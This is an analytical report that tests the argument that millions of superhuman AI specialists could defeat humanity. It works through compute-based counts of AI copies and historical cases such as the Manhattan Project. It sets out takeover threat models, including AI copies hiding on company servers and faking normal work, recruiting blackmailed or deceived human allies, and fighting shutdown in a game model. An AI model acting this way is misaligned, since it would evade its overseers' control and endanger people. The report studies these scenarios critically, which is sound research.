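# Could a society of superhuman specialists be an unbeatable adversary? The "many geniuses" argument tested against cases

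## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The many-geniuses argument holds that humanity could not beat a large group of AI systems, each better than the best human at developing weapons, conducting diplomacy or planning strategy. No single system has to be all-powerful, or even good at more than one job. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and people who build AI now make versions of the argument. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses" that divides its effort among cyber operations, physical engineering, relationship building and statecraft.

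Suppose that several million copies (running instances) of one very capable AI model are pursuing a goal that nobody gave them. The weapons specialists design a cheap drone that existing air defences miss, but they have no factory to build it. The diplomacy specialists find a government that fears its neighbour and offer it drones in return for a factory, electricity and legal protection. The strategy specialists choose that government over a dozen others, decide how many drones to hand over, and keep the deal secret until the factory runs at full output. Each group removes an obstacle that would have stopped the others.

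### The five steps

The story depends on five separate claims:

1. Individual skill: each member beats the best human in its field.
2. Numbers and speed: there are very many members, and they think fast.
3. Working together: the members want the same outcome and do not defect from one another.
4. Turning skill into power: they convert what they know into weapons, allies, money and territory.
5. Opponents failing to answer in time: everyone else reacts too late, or too weakly, to change the result.

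The conclusion depends on all of these conditions. Ten brilliant negotiators are too few to be an unbeatable adversary. Millions of specialists who serve rival governments and firms largely cancel out one another's efforts, and a united group with no factories or allies has plans it cannot carry out. Even a group that has everything else can lose if its opponents copy its weapons, cut off its electricity or threaten something it cannot risk losing.

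If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power). At 95% per step, it has a 77% chance. These numbers are illustrations, and the steps are not independent, since a group with superb strategists will presumably find allies more easily. Strength at one step can also make up for weakness at another. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, for example, requires only AI systems of roughly human skill, because it assumes enormous numbers of them and close coordination.

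Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that every link between AI and catastrophe needs its own evidence. A spectacular test score supports the link about skill and leaves the others where they were. They write a system's effective power as

*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

where *c* stands for cognitive capabilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for the authority that people have delegated to the system, *k* for coordination and coupling, and *η* for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. They leave *F* unspecified, so nobody can calculate anything with it. It is still a useful reminder of how much "skill" leaves out. Individual skill is *c*, working together is *k*, resources and authority belong to turning skill into power, and the opponents are somewhere inside *η*. Numbers and speed have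 no letter of their own, although the many-geniuses argument depends heavily on both.

### Which objection bears on which step

Objections about coordination apply to step 3, working together. Copies of one model seem likely to share a purpose, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of one of Bostrom's chapters, lists well-aligned goals among the benefits of duplicating a digital mind. But human groups owe much of their collective intelligence to the differences between their members. How far a collection of near-identical language models can get the same benefit is an open question in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report notes that specialisation in present AI collectives is often superficial, such as giving the same generalist model different prompts, and that the gains often come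 from doing many things at once. Greater similarity between the members of a society of specialists therefore makes their common purpose more plausible, but also makes it harder to see what their specialisation adds.

Adding more geniuses may also achieve less than one would expect. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter called PhilGoetz estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. PhilGoetz had not put the data online, so the exact figure deserves little weight. PhilGoetz attributed the fall to the organisation of science, which cannot absorb most of what scientists produce. Another commenter, who had worked on the material graphene, thought the cause was that problems get harder, since the early experiments were simple and each later one was much harder. If either explanation is right, a thousand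 times as many geniuses would produce far less than a thousand times the results.

Step 4, turning skill into power, faces objections about resources and physical limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough, and that building things takes time, energy and materials however good the design is. They call superintelligence "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", but concede that such limits rarely settle whether a particular feat is possible. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts the link between intelligence and power itself. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse. Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, another summary from the same reading group, asks whether an elephant facing a mouse might be closer, since an elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but no dominion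 over mice. The analogy shows that greater intelligence doesn't always bring power, but not that it would fail to do so for systems that can already order goods, hire people and write software. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman raise a narrower doubt about how much extra skill at long-range planning helps.

Adaptation and deterrence are objections to step 5, the claim that opponents fail to respond in time. Much of the debate uses Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage*, which means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves very rapidly, even against nuclear deterrents. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS),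 gives the contrary view that an attacker would have to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened, and that the rival can keep its nuclear command systems physically disconnected from outside networks.

One reply is that humans can't judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that speculating about this might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning against complacency, but the many-geniuses argument needs the deterrent to fail, and assuming that it would is unjustified if humans can't judge.

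### Dangerous and intractable adversaries

An intractable adversary is an opponent that the other side cannot defeat, deter, contain, or bargain with on acceptable terms. The Soviet Union could have destroyed every large American city, and the United States could not have defeated it at a bearable cost. But it was not intractable, because the United States deterred it, contained it to a considerable degree, and signed arms treaties with it.

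A group of AI systems could likewise do terrible damage and still be an opponent that people can deal with. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish severe harm from permanent defeat, and say that an argument for permanent defeat has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Intractability also differs from a decisive strategic advantage, because a group that nobody can eliminate, deter, contain or buy off may still be too weak to rule anyone.

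People often infer intractability from intelligence alone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of differing opinions about AI risk, identifies six chains of reasoning, from four speakers, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and can therefore model, predict and exploit people, so humans cannot control, negotiate with or contest it. These chains go almost directly from step 1 to the conclusion, with no mention of factories, allies or how long any of it takes.

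Bargaining is the least obvious of the four options, and *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models it as a small game between human authorities and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the range of a human mind. The humans either trust the AGI or try to shut it down first, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the humans trust it and it cooperates, both sides do well. If they trust it and it fights, it gains control, which is a catastrophe for the humans. If they shut down an AGI that would have cooperated, they lose its benefits and it gets nothing. The outcome depends on Δ, the AGI's net incentive to fight. If Δ is below zero, an AGI that humans trust does best by cooperating. If Δ is zero or more, the only equilibrium is conflict, in which the humans try to shut the AGI down and it fights. Expecting an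 attack raises Δ, so fear on one side can itself rule out a peaceful outcome. The game leaves out partial deals, guarantees and third parties, which make up much of real bargaining.

### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence and his superpowers

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far exceed the human level. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter, roughly as humans are compared with chimpanzees.

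The three forms of superintelligence suit different work. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where one person running at ten times normal speed finishes ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Collectives do best on tasks that split into parts people can solve and check separately. A society of specialists would have some of each form's advantages, but it is mainly a candidate for collective superintelligence. This matters for strategy because Bostrom suspects that some strategic thinking is hard to split up this way.

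He also lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI to take control of the world, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises:

| Superpower | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improvements to the AI's own abilities |
| Strategizing | Plans that reach distant goals and overcome opposition |
| Social manipulation | Human support and escape from human control |
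| Hacking | Computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Money to spend on the takeover |

Weapons, diplomacy and strategy correspond roughly to technology research, social manipulation and strategizing. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capability of the rest of civilisation, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. The rest of civilisation includes every laboratory, ministry and company, along with whatever AI systems they use. A group could therefore satisfy step 1 by beating the best human in every field and still hold no superpower.

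Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence at a level between those two. Their system reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time. It is a match for a whole research field or a large corporation, but still falls far short of everyone else combined. The superpowers also don't have to arrive together. Bostrom thought it conceivable that a very large collective of human-like minds would have the economic superpower but lack the strategic one.

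### Capability and motive

The argument's five steps assume that a group of AI systems is hostile and concern what it could do. How likely hostility is, which depends on how developers train AI systems and what the systems learn from it, is a separate question. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* deliberately leaves motive aside, and Amodei gives his country of geniuses a fairly good shot at taking over the world only "if for some reason it chose to do so". Neither hostility nor overwhelming power implies the other. The two questions are not fully separate, though, because whether a bargain is possible depends on the group's goals.

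This report tests the argument's steps against nine cases. The country of geniuses tests what numbers and speed add. The atomic bomb projects test how quickly gathered talent can produce a weapon and how quickly a rival can catch up. The Iberian conquests test whether a small force can win through allies, and Napoleon and Bismarck test how far one exceptional leader can get before opponents learn. Chess engines that start without a piece test how far skill can make up for missing material. AI teams in mathematics test whether many copies work well together, while AI research that needs laboratories and factories tests how much the need for physical work limits what skill can achieve. Persuasion and crisis games test whether AI can win people over and manage a confrontation. The last case tests whether opponents could respond in time with the defences, deterrents and rival AI systems available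 to them.

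## A country of geniuses: how many minds, at what speed

The second step of the argument, numbers and speed, rests largely on a thought experiment with three main versions. In Wei Dai's *Modest Superintelligences* (2012), the society consists of copies of one extraordinary human. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* requires hundreds of millions of AIs, but each needs only ordinary human ability. The country of geniuses that Amodei described in January 2026 has tens of millions of members, who are each more capable than any living expert and also think faster.

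| Version | Members | Number | Speed (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai, first stage | Human clones with von Neumann's intelligence | 10^5 | 1 |
| Dai, second stage | Emulations of von Neumann's brain | 10^10 | 10 |
| Dai, third stage | The same | 10^20 | 1,000 |
| Karnofsky | AI systems of roughly human ability | Several hundred million | About 1 |
| Amodei | AI systems beyond any Nobel laureate or statesman | 50 million | 10 |

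### Cloning von Neumann

Dai was proposing a plan for a good future, not describing an enemy, and the plan was meant to work even if AI never improved itself explosively. In the first stage, a government would raise 100,000 clones with the intelligence of the mathematician John von Neumann, educating and indoctrinating them from birth to work together on one goal. That goal might be the second stage, creating 10 billion emulations of von Neumann (software that reproduces his brain). Dai thought that any nation that completed the first stage would have a reasonable chance of gaining an insurmountable lead in the technologies that would decide the future.

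Dai's total is wrong by a factor of ten. Dai allows $10 million per clone and puts the total at $100 billion, comparable to the Apollo programme, but 100,000 clones at that price would cost $1 trillion. The mistake may be in the number of clones, since the discussion under the post is about 10,000, which would fit the lower total. Dai reckoned that $100 billion was about 0.25% of the world's yearly output, so $1 trillion would be about 2.5%. A rich country could still pay that over a few decades, but it would cost as much as ten Apollo programmes.

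Clones would also fall short of the original, as the commenter Donald Hobson pointed out. Suppose that genes account for half the variation in intelligence and that von Neumann was one in a billion, or six standard deviations above average. The best guess is then that half of his advantage was genetic, so a typical clone would be three standard deviations above average, or about one in 750. Luck in upbringing and development would lift some clones higher, but if that guess about his genes is right, only about one in 90,000 would match him, and the whole project would produce roughly one clone as intelligent as he was.

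This objection doesn't apply to AI, because copying a trained model also copies everything it has learned. Another objection does apply. A commenter asked why the world's millions of educated people aren't already a superintelligence. If the reason is that they coordinate badly, the commenter said, then Dai's plan assumes the hard part is already solved. Dai replied that clones with the same upbringing would share values and goals, and that existing groups contain very few von Neumanns. Ten thousand copies of the most intelligent person should achieve much more than the 10,000 most intelligent people, because the 10,000th is far less productive than the first. Dai's evidence was that very few people have a "known for" list on Wikipedia nearly as long as von Neumann's. This evidence is thin, and another commenter doubted that such lists measure genius at all.

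### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Karnofsky's version of the argument assumes only human-level AI. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI would already have the hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, which might take their number into the billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

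Karnofsky concedes that if the copies' aim became obvious, humans could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of them. The copies would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies, whether persuaded, paid, deceived or blackmailed, might rent it in their own names. Other copies might stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of normal work. The headquarters would then expand until people hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

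None of this is absurd, but it makes the argument depend on secrecy and human allies at least as much as on the several hundred million copies. If people discover the population early, it may lose most of its members in an afternoon.

### Fifty million geniuses

Amodei asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. The new country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else can take. Its members could specialise in "software design, cyber operations, R&D for physical technologies, relationship building, and statecraft". Subgroups of copies might have extra training for particular tasks, so this version of the argument is the closest to a society of specialists.

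Amodei argues mostly by analogy that such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world. People worried that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union might dominate the world, so he reasons that a much smarter country could do it. But both states failed even though they already had armies, heavy industry and territory. The country of geniuses starts with more intelligence than they had, but with almost no army, industry or territory.

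He calls the geniuses' lack of bodies the best possible counterargument. He answers that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or build a fleet of robots. He also doubts that control requires a physical presence, because people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. That last point is the most convincing, since working through people needs no new technology, but it leaves the geniuses dependent on people who can refuse, make mistakes or call the police.

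### From computing power to copies

Karnofsky and Amodei both assume that the hardware that trained a model can run copies of it. The calculation is a single division:

copy-years = training operations ÷ operations per copy per year

The worked example has three assumptions: training took 10^26 operations, or basic steps of arithmetic; the model has 10^11 active parameters, which are the numbers inside it that take part in producing each token; and each copy produces 10 tokens a second. A token is about three-quarters of a word, and a copy-year is one copy running for one year.

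1. Each active parameter costs about 2 operations per token, so a token costs 2 × 10^11 operations.
2. At 10 tokens a second, a copy uses 2 × 10^12 operations a second.
3. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy-year costs about 6.3 × 10^19 operations.
4. Dividing 10^26 by 6.3 × 10^19 gives about 1.6 million copy-years.

The number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. If it took 100 days, the same hardware could run about 5.8 million copies side by side and deliver those 1.6 million copy-years in the same time. In practice it would run fewer, because chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train one.

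Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations a second for each copy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 317 million copy-years. This is 200 times the result of the worked example, because his training run is 10,000 times larger and each of his copies needs 50 times as many operations a second.

Those two differences are connected. Developers get the most from a training budget by enlarging the model and its training data together, so a hundred times more training computation goes with a model about ten times larger. Each copy then takes ten times as much computation to run, so a hundred times more computation runs only ten times as many copies. The researcher Tom Davidson used this reasoning in an estimate that appears in *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems would exist at first. He went from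 300,000 simultaneous copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 to 3 million copies of its successor and 30 million of the model after that. Applying the same rule to the worked example gives about 160 million copy-years at 10^30 operations, half of Karnofsky's figure. Karnofsky's number is therefore large mainly because he imagines a far larger training run, in about 2036.

Training runs at the end of 2026 are far smaller than that. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models could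 still have used more, and guessed that one recent family of Claude models has about 450 billion active parameters. For a model of that size, 10^26 operations would provide only about 350,000 copy-years.

The country of geniuses could be large despite Kaplan's figure, because a company that trains its models with little compute still owns all its other chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, OpenAI's chips would perform 10^26 operations in less than two days.

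If all of those chips ran only the model in the worked example, at 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed (a range Epoch AI has used for running models), they could support roughly 40 million to 250 million copies at once. Amodei's 50 million is therefore reasonable for existing hardware, as long as a genius needs no more computing power than the example model and produces only 10 tokens a second. The low cost of training helps the argument here, since it suggests that a very capable mind may not need an enormous model.

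Dai's later stages would need far more computing power than any such hardware could supply. If a human-speed mind needs Karnofsky's 10^14 operations a second, the second stage, with 10 billion emulations at ten times human speed, needs 10^25. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that the world would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027. That is about 10^23 operations a second, or 1% of what the second stage requires. The third stage would need a hundred trillion times the projected total.

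### How many workers a copy is worth

A copy that produces 10 tokens a second is not necessarily equivalent to one human worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) tried two ways of converting GPT-5's estimated output of 19 trillion tokens a day into a number of human workers. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people.

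The second conversion uses software tasks for which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had also timed people. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the same output equals the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, taken as 10^15 operations a second, and got about 100,000.

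The second conversion is the better guide because it measures finished work. It also shows that a genius could need much more computation than the worked example assumes. If a model reaches its best results only by thinking at great length, a company may have millions of competent copies but only thousands working at genius level.

### What speed adds

The tenfold speed advantage is less certain than it looks. In an earlier essay, which *Counting AGIs* quotes, Amodei based his range of 10 to 100 times human speed on AI systems writing a page in maybe 20 seconds. At 500 words a page, that is 1,500 words a minute, which is far faster than anyone writes but only about four times Epoch AI's estimate of how fast people think.

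Faster chips and different settings can raise the speed, but on the same hardware, running copies at the highest speed means running fewer of them. Dean calculated this trade-off for a very large model on 1,000 of the specialised chips he expected in 2027. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The fast copies are 30 times quicker, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls to about a fifteenth. Dean expected a leading company to choose something in between, with about 300,000 copies at 20 times human thinking speed.

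Speed is still valuable when each step of a problem depends on the previous one. If a government needs a week to agree on a response, a group that thinks ten times faster has the equivalent of ten weeks to prepare for it. Extra copies can't fully replace speed, because some reasoning is hard to split between them.

Amodei concedes that the response time of the physical world, or of the software that the geniuses use, may limit them. The effect is easy to calculate. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

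1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If half of a project's time goes on thinking and half on waiting for deliveries, experiments or other people, thinking ten times faster makes the project 1.8 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it just under 2 times faster. The geniuses would keep most of their advantage in software and planning, which involve little waiting, but lose much of it in building weapons or winning over a government.

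### What the count leaves out

AI companies need computing power for more than running copies of a model. Dean expected a leading company in late 2027 to use only about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, because extra researchers would have too few experiments to run. Applied to OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, a 6% share would cut the 40 million to 250 million copies to between 2.5 million and 15 million. Actual shares are roughly similar. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that serving customers took up less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first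 half of 2026. A hostile group that wanted all the computing power would have to take it from researchers and paying customers, who would notice.

A smaller group is easier to hide. Running Karnofsky's 317 million copies for a year would take the equivalent of at least 32 million H100s. Dean projected that the entire world would have 40 million at the end of 2026. Chips will be better and more plentiful by 2036, when Karnofsky sets his scenario, but that is still a lot of hardware to hide. The 1.6 million copies in the worked example would need only about 32,000 H100s, even at 10% efficiency, which would fit in one data centre. Efficient models therefore make a small secret population more plausible, but not one large enough to outnumber its opponents.

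Copies also share blind spots. Suppose that ten reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw in a plan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If they are copies that miss it for the same reason, the chance is still 30%. Partial similarity does a surprising amount of damage too. When *n* advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their judgements is only as good as averaging

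*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent advisers. Giving copies different training, information or tools would lower the correlation, and none of this stops a million copies from writing a million different programs. But it matters for strategy, where the whole group may be acting on one mistaken judgement, and where an opponent who learns to deceive one copy may be able to deceive them all.

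Power also depends on more than head count. Karnofsky notes that his copies would outnumber the personnel of the United States armed forces by more than a hundred to one. Those personnel have ships, aircraft, bases and a government that pays for them, while the copies would have to obtain all of this from people who may not want to provide it. Adding more copies might also bring diminishing returns. Karnofsky reasonably concludes that a hostile population this large would be a "civilization-level problem", but humanity's defeat would be certain only if the copies could turn their knowledge into working weapons before anyone stopped them or caught up.

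## The atomic bomb projects, 1939 to 1949

Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, is the closest historical case of many geniuses developing a weapon. Its staff included von Neumann, whom Dai wanted to clone, and several of the best physicists alive. The staff began arriving in March 1943 and tested a bomb 28 months later. Germany had physicists of the same caliber but produced no bomb. The Soviet Union began its full-scale effort in August 1945 and tested a bomb in August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly.

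### The American project

Los Alamos was a small part of the Manhattan Project, which the US Army set up in the summer of 1942. The whole project cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the breakdown:

| Where the money went | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium plants) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium plant) | 390 | 21% |
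| Special operating materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead and heavy-water plants | 64 | 3% |

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, argues from these figures that the bomb project was more industrial production than scientific research. About 80% of the money went to plants that made fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

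The workforce was just as lopsided. It peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944, according to Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, only 22 months after the bomb had been little more than an idea on paper. Turnover was so high that about 485,000 people, or one in every 250 Americans, had worked on the project by August 1945. Los Alamos employed about 2,500 at its peak, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*. The paper also reports that the contractor at Hanford interviewed 262,000 people and hired 94,000 to keep an average of 22,500 at work. One plant at Oak Ridge used more than 12,000 tons of silver on loan from the Treasury, and by the end of the war the site consumed close to 1% of the country's electricity.

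More brilliant designers could not have saved much time once the plants were under construction. By mid-August 1945, Oak Ridge had enriched enough uranium for only one bomb, which the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August. Hanford's first plutonium reached Los Alamos in about February 1945, and the laboratory tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July. If the plants had gone no faster, designers who needed no time at all would have saved at most five months in a project of almost three years.

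Greater skill could have saved more time before 1942 than at Los Alamos. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum explaining why a bomb was possible. The memorandum apparently took them a few days, but the first test came more than five years later. Popp and colleagues think a well-organised and well-funded programme could have finished the early research in much less than the three years it took. A group of AI specialists might therefore have begun building the plants a year or two earlier.

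### What individuals contributed

Von Neumann joined the project in September 1943. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John von Neumann*, he worked on the immense calculations the bomb required, made his main contribution to the design of the plutonium bomb, and sat on the committee that chose the target cities. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who also worked at Los Alamos, wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's belonged to a species superior to humans.

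Even so, the United States would probably have had an atomic bomb in 1945 without von Neumann. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and a different design, and Oak Ridge made enough uranium for three or four such bombs by the end of the year. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, expected about a dozen bombs by then, most of them plutonium. If nobody else could have done von Neumann's part, the United States would have lacked most of those bombs without him. Somebody else might well have done it, because Oppenheimer had put several other famous physicists on the same work.

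Oppenheimer's contribution was largely organisational. Bethe and a colleague credit him with reorganising the laboratory as soon as someone suggested a way round its hardest technical problem, and with recruiting the right expert to direct the new work.

The theorists also depended on little-remembered workers. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes the laboratory's human "computers", who did calculations with desktop machines. In the spring of 1943 there were about a dozen volunteers, many married to scientists. Their supervisor, Mary Frankel, turned the physicists' questions into problems the group could solve in a few hours or days. AI specialists would have an advantage here, since copies of them could do this kind of work.

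The boldest claim for any one person's importance is about Groves, who was not a scientist. His biographer, Robert Norris, calls him the project's "indispensable man" and, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Meet General Groves*, judges it highly unlikely that the bomb would have been ready when it was without him. Biographers may overrate their subjects. But most of the money and nearly all of the workers were at the plants, so the person who got the plants built plausibly mattered more to when the bomb was ready than any single physicist did.

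### Why Germany had no bomb

Germany started its uranium project in September 1939, almost three years before the Manhattan Project. Its scientists included Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, and Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, the splitting of uranium that releases nuclear energy. Yet the project stayed tiny. The historian Mark Walker counts a few dozen scientists in its first two years, and Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for its entire wartime budget.

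Part of the explanation is that Germany seemed to be winning and had no obvious need for a new weapon. That changed in the winter of 1941–42, and Army Ordnance, the weapons office that ran the project, asked its scientists when they could deliver a bomb. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, they answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would require great resources and could not be built soon. The army decided to continue laboratory research but not to build an industry.

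Germany did find the money for another weapon, the V-2 rocket. It cost about 2 billion marks, 200 times the budget of the uranium project. Popp and colleagues estimate that this was about as heavy a burden on the German economy as the Manhattan Project was on the American one. The V-2 programme also used some 60,000 forced labourers and concentration camp prisoners, a third of whom died. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, approved the rocket programme in June 1942 after he had given up on an atomic bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he later recalled that "the physicists themselves didn't want to put much into it".

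Money would not have removed every obstacle. Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States, and Popp and colleagues consider a uranium bomb completely out of its reach. They think an aggressive project begun by mid-1940 might have produced a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but was very unlikely to succeed. Large plants would also have been targets. The Norwegian resistance and Allied bombers stopped production at the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water for Germany's reactor experiments.

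Poor organisation made matters worse. HistoryNet describes the Nazi regime as a mess of competing bureaucracies, but notes that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun got what he wanted from them. The German bomb project had no comparable advocate. Karl Becker, a trained chemist who headed Army Ordnance, killed himself in April 1940, and his successor had no ties to science. Heisenberg said after the war that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men.

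Historians disagree about how well the German scientists understood their work. Popp and colleagues argue that nobody in Germany ever did what Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days. Heisenberg's account of a nuclear explosive took up half a page of a 42-page report on reactors. In its February 1942 review, the army praised plutonium as an explosive, but nobody had acted on the idea since it came up in 1940. On this view, Germany never started a bomb programme, so it did not fail at one.

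Walker reads the evidence differently in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990). He maintains that the German project was a weapons programme and that the team knew what it was doing, and he still regards the German and American projects as comparable until the summer of 1942. Much of the dispute is about what ten German scientists said at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held and secretly recorded them in 1945. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic, then gave a confused account of how much uranium it would need. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker attributes much of this confusion to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. That may explain what Heisenberg said that evening, but it doesn't explain why six years of research had produced no sound written estimate.

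Some of the scientists gave a more flattering account. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the others at Farm Hall that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle. Erich Bagge, another of the ten, privately said it was absurd to claim this of all of them. According to The New York Review of Books, Heisenberg later explained the failure by saying that the effort was far too great for Germany in wartime.

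Neither historical account much supports the idea that gathering geniuses is enough. If Walker is right, Germany had much of the necessary knowledge but no industry to use it. If Popp and colleagues are right, some of the world's best physicists went years without doing a crucial calculation that would have taken a few days, because nobody told them to and they did not think to do it themselves. AI specialists who wanted a weapon would presumably do the calculation, but they would still need the industry to build it.

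### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet spies learned in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. The most valuable of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team who moved to Los Alamos in 1944 and passed on details of the American design. But Soviet leaders did little with the intelligence. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of a book by the historian David Holloway, the secret police chief Lavrentii Beria suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources.

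After Hiroshima removed Soviet doubts about the bomb, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, "Ask for whatever you like." Kurchatov decided to follow the route the Americans had already taken. Uranium came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and later from Central Asian mines worked by prisoners, according to The New York Review of Books. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the bomb, and Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000. The Soviet project thus involved at least as many people as the American one, with a much poorer economy to support it.

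Holloway's best estimate is that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any espionage, so the spies saved it two or three years. The stolen information was useful only because Soviet physicists were good enough to understand it. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* stresses the physicists' outstanding nuclear research before the German invasion and the government's power to concentrate people, materials and money on a single goal.

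In August 1945, Kurchatov had capable physicists, a good deal of information about a bomb design, and proof that the design worked. He still needed four years, a year longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. The war had devastated the Soviet economy, which accounts for some of the delay. But if knowledge had been the main obstacle, the stolen secrets should have removed most of that obstacle.

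Fuchs also shows how much the condition of common purpose matters. He was only one member of the Los Alamos staff, but he wanted a different outcome and helped shorten the American monopoly. A society of AI copies that shared one purpose would probably keep its secrets longer than Los Alamos did.

### What the monopoly was worth

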